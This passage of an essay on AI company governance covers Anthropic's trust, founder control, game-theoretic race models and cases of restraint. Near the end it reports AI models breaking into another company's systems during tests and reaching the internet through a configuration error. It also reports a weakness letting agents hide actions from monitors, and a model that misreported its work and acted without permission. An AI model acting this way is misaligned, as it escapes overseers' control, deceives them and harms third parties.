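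Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumes that the warning is meant to give trustees time to act through their directors. That time could be too short, since finding four qualified people willing to overrule management might take longer than the few weeks between a final safety test and a launch.

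One empty seat can also remove the trust's majority. In early October 2026, loops counted three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and one trust seat left vacant by a resignation in May. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he would have decided if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it.

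The trustees have changed. The first five included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, but only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Bernanke has more experience of institutions under stress than most alignment researchers, but none of the four is known for assessing whether AI systems are safe, so they would depend on others for that judgment.

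### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that large enough supermajorities of its stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company wanted a way to fix mistakes because it had never tried anything like the trust. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

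The objection about secrecy still applied three years later. In October 2026, loops found no clause in Anthropic's corporate charter that would let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the clause must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public at the time, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on a few specified matters but entitle them to no money. Anthropic warns in the filing that ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

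Anthropic has protected its trust well against pension funds and hedge funds, but much less well against the people who work there. At OpenAI, employees had to threaten mass resignation to reverse the board's decision, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff could overrule the trustees through a procedure. That might be better if the trustees ever made a terrible mistake, but it also makes overruling them easier, because nobody has to quit.

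A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the single Class F share that gives them control. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. A chief executive dismissed by the trust's directors could therefore stay on the board with the other founders' votes and help organize a campaign to overrule the trust.

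### Companies that rely on their owners' judgment

Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Its founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014, and later spent years negotiating for more legal independence, which Google refused in 2021. If the lab's head wanted to hold back a model and Alphabet's management disagreed, the head could argue or resign but could not appeal to anyone whose job was to put safety first.

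Alphabet earns most of its money outside Google DeepMind and could afford a long delay better than a company that sells little except AI, so Google DeepMind isn't necessarily the most reckless developer. But Alphabet's managers weigh the delay against the needs of Google's search engine and other businesses, and they can change their minds at any time.

Investors have less power over the chief executive at Meta than at most companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot replace him if he gives up profit for safety. If investor pressure were the main obstacle to caution, Meta should be one of the most cautious companies in the industry.

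But at Meta, founder control helped the company ignore some investors who wanted more caution about children's safety. Shareholder activists spent years trying to raise the issue at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about harm to children, according to the Reuters story that Ya Libnan republished. The dispute was about social media, not AGI, but the same voting arrangement applies to both.

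Founder control removes investor pressure as a reason for taking risks but leaves the founder's own reasons, which may include wealth, rivalry or a sincere belief that the product is good for people. It is also common and has not generally been bad for investors. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, which can give founders extra votes. Lichtenberg reported on a study of technology companies listed with such shares since 1980, by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In the three years after listing, they returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks. Successful founders can more easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the returns. Still, the returns are little evidence that founders use their freedom to sacrifice profit.

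Anthropic's founders may be different. There are seven of them, they have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and they don't choose most of the board. Anyone who trusts the arrangement is still relying heavily on the founders' character.

### Critics from two directions

Some critics think these bodies are too weak. After the OpenAI crisis, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that even very unusual governance cannot be relied on to contain the profit motive. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes the same argument, citing mainly the influence of the employees and suppliers it calls superstakeholders.

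The chapter's criticism of Anthropic's trust is more specific and concerns who can enforce it. The trust has a purpose but no named beneficiaries, so someone else must have the right to sue trustees who neglect that purpose. Anthropic's lawyers say the company can sue, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Stockholders might sue a trustee who harmed the company, but they would be unlikely to sue one who allowed a risky but profitable launch.

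The chapter also considers paying staff differently. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had accidents. Some harms would show up within three years, but a dangerous flaw might take much longer to surface, and whoever measured safety would control everyone's pay. The chapter suggests having an outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust, measure it. The company could also pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that it need not repay if it meets its social goals, but there may not be many investors willing to lose money when the company behaves well.

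Jesse Fried, also of Harvard Law School, worries that such bodies can be too strong. He compares OpenAI's old board to the one at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an independent board to guard its social mission. After Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states responded by withdrawing almost $1 billion in pension money from Unilever. Fried told Fortune that the board's members could act as they pleased, however badly Unilever suffered, and that nobody could easily remove them.

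Fried's complaint comes close to describing the purpose of a safety board, because a board that could never seriously damage investors could not stop a very profitable launch. But he has identified a real problem. Directors whom nobody can remove may be foolish, badly informed or wrong about the danger, and investors who fear that will charge more for their money. OpenAI's history suggests that the risk is smaller in practice than the formal rules imply, since most of its supposedly irremovable directors were gone within a week.

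### What the defenders say

Anthropic's trust is meant for extreme events, not everyday conflicts between safety and profit. The company expects few such conflicts because it believes that commercial success pays for its safety research. Trustees could make sure, for example, that the company's leaders have reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to recommend it to others. When Bernanke joined, he said in Anthropic's statement that AI's effects would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it".

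Foundations own or control many European companies in other industries, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that such companies have been fairly profitable and may be better at resisting short-term pressure or keeping to a mission. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but think of themselves as the firm's owners. OpenAI's boards overlap, which leaves little distance, and Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which makes it harder for them to feel like owners. Few of the European companies have faced costs close to those of the AI race.

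The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends private ownership on other grounds. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop AGI under a government's rules, and that people and institutions worldwide be able to buy shares. He compares this model with alternatives such as a secret national project or a new international laboratory. The model could start quickly because companies, shares and property rights already exist, and foreigners who owned part of the leading company would have less reason to fear or sabotage it.

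Wide ownership could bring shareholders' interests closer to the public's. In the earlier example, the fund that owned 1% of every listed company had good financial reasons to reject the dangerous launch. A company owned by much of the world would have many shareholders in a similar position. But they would need enough voting power to influence decisions, and the share structures of Anthropic and Meta give outside investors a claim on profits but no way to outvote the founders. Very poor people also could not afford many shares. Bostrom's model relies on government rules for much of safety, so it supports private ownership more than it supports leaving safety to the owners.

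### What would count as a real test

If a trust or committee never openly opposes management, outsiders can't tell whether it is effective. Managers may be behaving well because they know it could step in, or it may be approving everything they propose.

A convincing test would need a decision that cost the owners a lot and that the managers opposed. Suppose OpenAI has finished a model and a rival is about to release a similar one. Altman wants to launch, but the safety committee orders a three-month delay, and the expected loss of sales cuts the company's value by 10%. If the order still stood after three months and the committee's members kept their seats, premise 2 would be false for OpenAI. If employees threatened to leave and the foundation replaced the committee's chair, it would be a repeat of the events of 2023, this time over an actual safety decision.

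The equivalent at Anthropic would be that the trust replaced directors who refused to delay a model, and the founders and staff accepted the decision. Their acceptance matters more than the trust's vote because they could overrule the trust and own enough shares to lose a lot of money. If Amodei himself wanted the delay, it would reflect well on him but would not test the trust.

Such a test may never come, or may come too late to be useful. In the meantime, Anthropic could publish every agreement that binds its trustees, including the exact majority needed to overrule them. OpenAI's committee could report how many releases it has reviewed and how many it has delayed or changed. Both bodies could also say whether they have their own technical advisers and whether employees can bring them concerns without going through management, since a board can't use its legal powers to stop a launch it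 only learns about from Twitter.

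## Whether competition punishes the company that holds back

Premise 3 is that a company that holds back falls behind its rivals and that the risk remains anyway. Either of these claims can be true without the other.

A company whose rivals depend on copying its results could lose a lot of business by holding back and still make the world safer. By contrast, a developer that removes its model's ability to help design viruses would lose almost no business, because few customers pay for that ability. But the removal would achieve very little if a criminal could get the same help from a rival's model.

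Both claims are most plausible when several companies are only months apart and building similar systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such a race, which can be used to calculate how much the cautious company loses and how much risk it removes.

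### A race in which the fastest team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple early model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and nothing the others do afterwards matters. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of one.

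Three other numbers affect how much safety the teams choose:

- The number of teams, *n*.
- Enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who builds a working AI. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
- The importance of capability, *μ*. Each team's capability falls somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

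If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each chooses 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

To see why, suppose both teams are at 0.5 and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. The AI has a 50% chance of failing, so a win is worth half as much as a working AI, and the gain is half a point. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds one point to the risk of disaster, which is a loss of half a point. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level. If both teams were at any higher level, the gain would be larger than the loss and both would cut safety.

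The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster at full enmity:

| Teams and importance of capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Less enmity always reduces the danger. If two teams at *μ* = 1 knew nothing about capabilities and each considered losing only half as bad as a disaster, both would choose total safety.

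More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when all the teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. A team that is 0.2 ahead at full enmity chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot adjust its risks to a close race in this way.

Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what happens if one of the two teams commits to total safety, but their assumptions are enough to work it out. Suppose neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and *μ* = 1. If the other team keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 44%. But if the other team knows about the commitment, it no longer has to take such large risks to win, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The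 careful team then wins one race in three, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%.

In this version, the careful team falls behind, as premise 3 predicts, but most of the risk disappears. The careful team's own chance of success also rises from 25% to 33%. It was 25% before because the team won half the time and its AI worked in half of those cases. These results depend on the rival believing the commitment, and on a winner-take-all race in which a single decision about safety determines the outcome.

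### Customers who want the unsafe product

Being first may matter less if safe and unsafe systems can be sold at the same time. The economist Joshua Gans considered that situation in *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?* He assumed that the danger is real, that safe AGI products are possible, and that some funders will pay for them even if this does not maximize profit. The last two assumptions favor the cautious side.

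Gans concluded that a developer with such funders still could not minimize the harm from AGI. Once for-profit companies have released unrestricted products, the socially minded developer has neither the incentive nor the ability to minimize their use. It also cannot preempt those companies by building AGI first.

A socially minded developer may be unable to win every customer from a for-profit rival, even by giving its safe model away. Suppose an unrestricted model costs $20 a month to run, and one customer values it at $100 a month and the safe model at $60. The unrestricted model is worth $40 more to her, so a for-profit company can charge her $30 and make a profit. If the company charged only its costs, the developer would have to pay her at least $20 a month to use the safe model instead. Another customer values the unrestricted model at only $10 more than the safe one, which is less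 than it costs to run, so he takes the free one.

The safe product therefore reduces the use of the unsafe one, but it doesn't attract the customers who most want a model without restrictions. Some of them may be the people most likely to misuse one.

The result depends on for-profit companies being able to build unrestricted AGI without the cautious developer's help and being free to sell it. The cautious developer could do much more if a law banned unrestricted products or if rivals needed its discoveries. The argument also concerns harm from products on the market. If the danger came mainly from training a system, even before anyone sold it, customers' preferences would matter less than who trained which systems.

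### Whether more competitors mean more danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread across more companies, a larger share goes to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

When the number of competing companies passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with different mathematics and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies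 race at an expected loss.

This might explain why executives warn about AI and build it anyway, but it doesn't show that holding back is useless. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The competitors slow down for much the same reason as the second team did in the earlier calculation.

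The model also suggests that restricting the industry's computing power may not make it safer. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. It also raises the risk of disaster in a crowded market, but can lower that risk when there are few competitors, because the companies spend part of the extra resources on safety.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified how caution by one company compares with a rule for everyone. He modeled three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but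 a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by up to a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
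| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The three developers in Gan's model race because each would gain much more by getting a month ahead of the others than the three would gain together by all moving a month sooner. Under a common rule, they would accept another month of delay if it reduced the danger, measured as cumulative hazard, by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for the wait for profits. A developer acting alone counts only its own third of the hazard it adds, so it would need three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. The chance of taking the prize from its rivals adds another 7.5 points. It therefore accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by at least 8.3 points, 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

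In this model, Gan's formula for the prize implies that the cautious developer would arrive about four years after its rivals and that its chance of winning would drop from one in three to about one in 80. The chance of catastrophe would still fall by 18 percentage points, though that is only 27% of the reduction if the same restriction applied to everyone. Premise 3 is therefore right about the company's losses but wrong that its caution leaves the risk unchanged.

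Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so the developers have the same reasons to race. If audits led all three developers in the model to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if they also followed a common rule on capability research.

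Gan emphasizes that the accord would not slow the race. But in his figures, spending five times as much on safety lowers the risk slightly more than one developer nearly stopping would. The accord doesn't require nearly that much spending, which is a reason to care about what the audits require.

He also found that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some results secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

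These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions. He took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it from data. When he started from 25%, a common rule reduced it to about 4%. He set the strength of the competition for the prize so that developers would choose to spend 50% on research, which means the model is not independent evidence that competition makes them race that hard. The model also leaves out the revenue developers earn from customers along the way.

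Premise 3 depends especially on Gan's assumption that each developer adds its own share of the danger, so that when one stops, part of the danger goes away automatically. If instead only the world's most advanced system is dangerous, a company in third place removes no risk by stopping unless its rivals respond, while a company in first place removes some, at least until the next one catches up.

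### Three payoff tables

The right choice for a cautious company depends on what kind of game the AI race is. People who think restraint is hopeless often call it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. The race could also be a different game.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, shows how the game changes with the probability of disaster. The tables below apply its method to two companies, A and B. If the AI is safe, the winner of the race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. If there is a disaster, each company loses 90. If both build, they have equal chances of winning, and if neither builds, both get 0. Each cell gives A's expected payoff first.

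**Prisoner's dilemma: a 5% chance of disaster**

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If B stops, A gets 5 by building and 0 by stopping. If B builds, A loses 4.5 by building and 14 by stopping. A therefore builds either way, and so does B, though both would be better off if both stopped. Neither can rely on the other's promise to stop unless someone can enforce it.

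**Stag hunt: a 20% chance of disaster, and only the winner's AI can cause it**

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now A wants to stop if B stops, because even winning unopposed is too dangerous. If B builds, A still wants to build, since the disaster may come anyway and A would rather win than lose. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. Two companies that trusted each other would both stop, with no need for punishment.

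**Stopping alone is best: a 20% chance of disaster from each AI that anyone builds**

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| A builds | −10, −26 | −32.4, −32.4 |

The only change is that a second AI adds a second chance of disaster. If both companies build, the combined probability is 36%, and each expects to lose 32.4. A loses less by stopping even if B carries on, though B may still destroy everything. Game theorists call this a harmony game.

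With these payoffs, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. Above 10%, they are in a stag hunt if only the winner's AI is dangerous. If each AI adds its own risk, they are in a stag hunt only between 10% and about 11%, and above 11% or so each company should stop even if others don't.

The thresholds depend on how bad a disaster is compared with how good it is to win. In these tables it is nine times as bad. If it were 99 times as bad, the prisoner's dilemma would end at 1%. If the two were equal, the dilemma would last until 50%, and stopping alone would not be the best choice at any probability short of certainty. The ratio depends partly on whose losses the company counts. A manager who thinks about everyone alive might use a ratio of 99 or far more. Shareholders who can lose only their investment might use a ratio close to one, which would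 keep them in a prisoner's dilemma at a level of danger the manager would find unacceptable.

### Irving's claim that stopping alone is rational

In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had hacked another company during a security test, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a frontier developer could rationally keep doing capabilities research. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as writing that "we are not in a Prisoners Dilemma". Irving's reasons were that the situation is very dangerous and that if one person or company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop.

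If the danger is great enough, and each additional developer adds to it, Irving is describing the situation in the third table. His other reason would matter even in a stag hunt, because a company that visibly stops building gives its rivals evidence that they can safely stop too. It would matter little in a true prisoner's dilemma, where a rival still does better by building after the company has stopped.

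Other people still see a prisoner's dilemma. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wrote that the leading US companies feel locked into one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China. Hammond wants the companies to coordinate rather than race. But managers who feel locked in may keep racing even if the payoffs have changed.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes two stronger versions of the view. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that if the US and China took AGI seriously, each would fear that falling even months behind could be permanent, so any agreement would be unstable. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence cannot work as it does with nuclear weapons, because a country that has stopped building cannot retaliate once its rival has secretly built a powerful AI and kept control of it. In his view, stopping would make sense only if the chance of disaster were well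 above 50%.

The post replies that how bad it would be to lose does not affect where the prisoner's dilemma ends. That boundary depends on whether a company would want to build even if its rival had really stopped, and a company whose rival has stopped cannot lose. This is correct, but Ash's worry still applies to whether a company can trust its rival to stop. In the stag hunt above, A should stop only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that B will too. If the chance of disaster were 12% instead of 20%, A would need to be about 81% sure. A company just past the boundary therefore needs very good evidence that its rivals will stop, and secret projects make such evidence hard to get.

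Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving that stopping alone was rational, but he was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier. Dario Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Anyone who accepts the upper half of that range, and who considers disaster at least nine times as bad as winning is good, should not describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether that person should favor stopping alone depends mostly on how much danger one more developer adds. That is harder to estimate, and Amodei's figure doesn't measure it because it covers AI in general.

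### When companies can watch each other

The payoff tables assume a single decision, but real companies can slow down, see what their rivals do and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company goes beyond what that knowledge can handle, both companies face a risk of disaster, which grows the further it goes.

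Each company weighs the danger against how much faster its profits would grow if it raced. In one of the paper's examples, profits would grow by an extra 0.5 per unit of time if both companies raced than if both kept pace with safety. If only one raced while its rival kept to the slower pace, its own profits would grow by an extra 1.0. The outcome depends on where the danger, measured on the same scale, falls relative to those two numbers:

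- Below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain a slower pace, because racing pays better even when both do it.
- Between 0.5 and 1.0, both racing and pacing can last. Each company does what it expects the other to do.
- Above 1.0, permanent racing is no longer stable. A leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

The example puts the danger at 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, gets a payoff of 0.3396. It would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race if it expects the rival to keep racing. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it will slow down too. With the same technology and the same danger, competition can therefore punish or reward the cautious company, depending on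 what its rival does after catching up.

These companies care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a slower pace would be easier to sustain if the companies also cared about harm to the public.

Secrecy makes holding back harder, because a company that can hide its progress until it releases a model can race for months before its rival finds out. Suppose safety improves at half the maximum speed of AI development and models stay hidden for six months. A company that secretly races gains three months of full-speed progress over a rival that keeps to the pace of safety, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could reduce the temptation to race by shortening the delay.

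In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studied companies that can stop but cannot start again. They found that when the danger is high, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in a stag hunt. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. Both may race until disaster is certain if the news travels slowly enough, or if each strongly suspects that the other is the kind of company that will never stop.

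Better monitoring does not always help. When the companies trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection means that each loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so neither wants to go first. Much faster detection solves this problem.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but in their model teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make one final choice about safety. In the newer models, companies learn whether a rival is still racing and can respond. Publishing test scores may make companies in a close race more reckless, while letting rivals verify a pause may help end the race.

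Executives' public statements don't show which game they think they are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei said he would prefer that. But people in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather everyone stop than everyone continue, and each would still keep building if the others stopped. Only the executives' behavior could show whether they would do the same.

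### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

All these models assume that companies calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online to play in pairs as rival technology companies, and 340 completed the experiment.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. Once the players had completed at least five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front then won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

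The more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, but it did not. People did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

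The clearest other pattern in the data was that participants copied their rivals. If the other player had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it too roughly doubled. This fits the idea that one company's shortcuts encourage others to take them, and suggests that visible caution might also spread.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern leaned the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

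Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have behaved without one. Players who acted unsafely also risked only their own winnings. In the real race, a rival's disaster could hurt even a company that holds back, and the experiment did not test whether people would hold back under that threat.

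## What companies have done when safety had a price

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of July 2026, many leaders of the American AI industry thought progress might soon have to slow but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training without waiting for other companies.

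Companies can promise restraint without giving anything up, so what they did when they had something to lose is better evidence. For each case of restraint, the table shows what the company gave up, whether it could have refused, how long the restraint lasted, and whether rivals followed or took advantage. The last two rows predate most of the industry's revenue.

| Case | Cost | Could the company have refused? | Duration | Rivals |
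|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Delays, and about 20% more computing for the work it monitors | Its own policy called for a halt | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Anthropic also paused some training |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A finished model | Yes | Until a successor in November | Anthropic released a stronger model |
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown sales | Yes | Under five months before a version for general sale | OpenAI later set similar limits |
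| Anthropic holds back the first Claude, 2022 | A head start | Yes | About a year | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Google holds back its chatbots, 2020 | A head start | Yes | About three years | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |

### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to score well on set tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to isolate its research systems and monitor its models more closely.

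OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Outsiders can't calculate the total cost because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its work it monitors. Investors are in effect paying for the monitoring, because the company will not pass the cost on to customers and does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

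The cost of the delay is even harder to estimate. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cited experts who thought the company had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate the break-in, but that is separate from the cost of the delay.

OpenAI held back one important kind of training, but it kept working on products and running smaller training jobs, and its research as a whole sped up. In mid-August, its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

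No one ordered OpenAI to pause, but it wasn't entirely free to continue. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Forlini noted that the policy committed OpenAI to pause development at that level while it worked out safeguards. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their published safety policies, which gives such commitments some legal force, although OpenAI writes its own policy and was already rewriting it.

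OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have followed without a pause. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that "safety is the product", since OpenAI won't last long if its products are unreliable.

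If Albergotti is right, the pause was mostly quality control, and the company gave up little it would have wanted to keep. This explanation is plausible for the work on Astra, because few businesses would let an AI agent into their systems if it might attack someone else's. It is less plausible for the monitoring of internal research, because customers never see that research, and if a model escapes from it, much of the damage falls on other companies.

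According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. It released GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September and at first limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

In OpenAI's own tests, the new model, Astra, behaved better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, went after the bait in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, so the two-week pause may have contributed little to it.

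The new security failed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, after roughly a week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

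### The model OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release over safety concerns. The model wrote better than its predecessors and finished more difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

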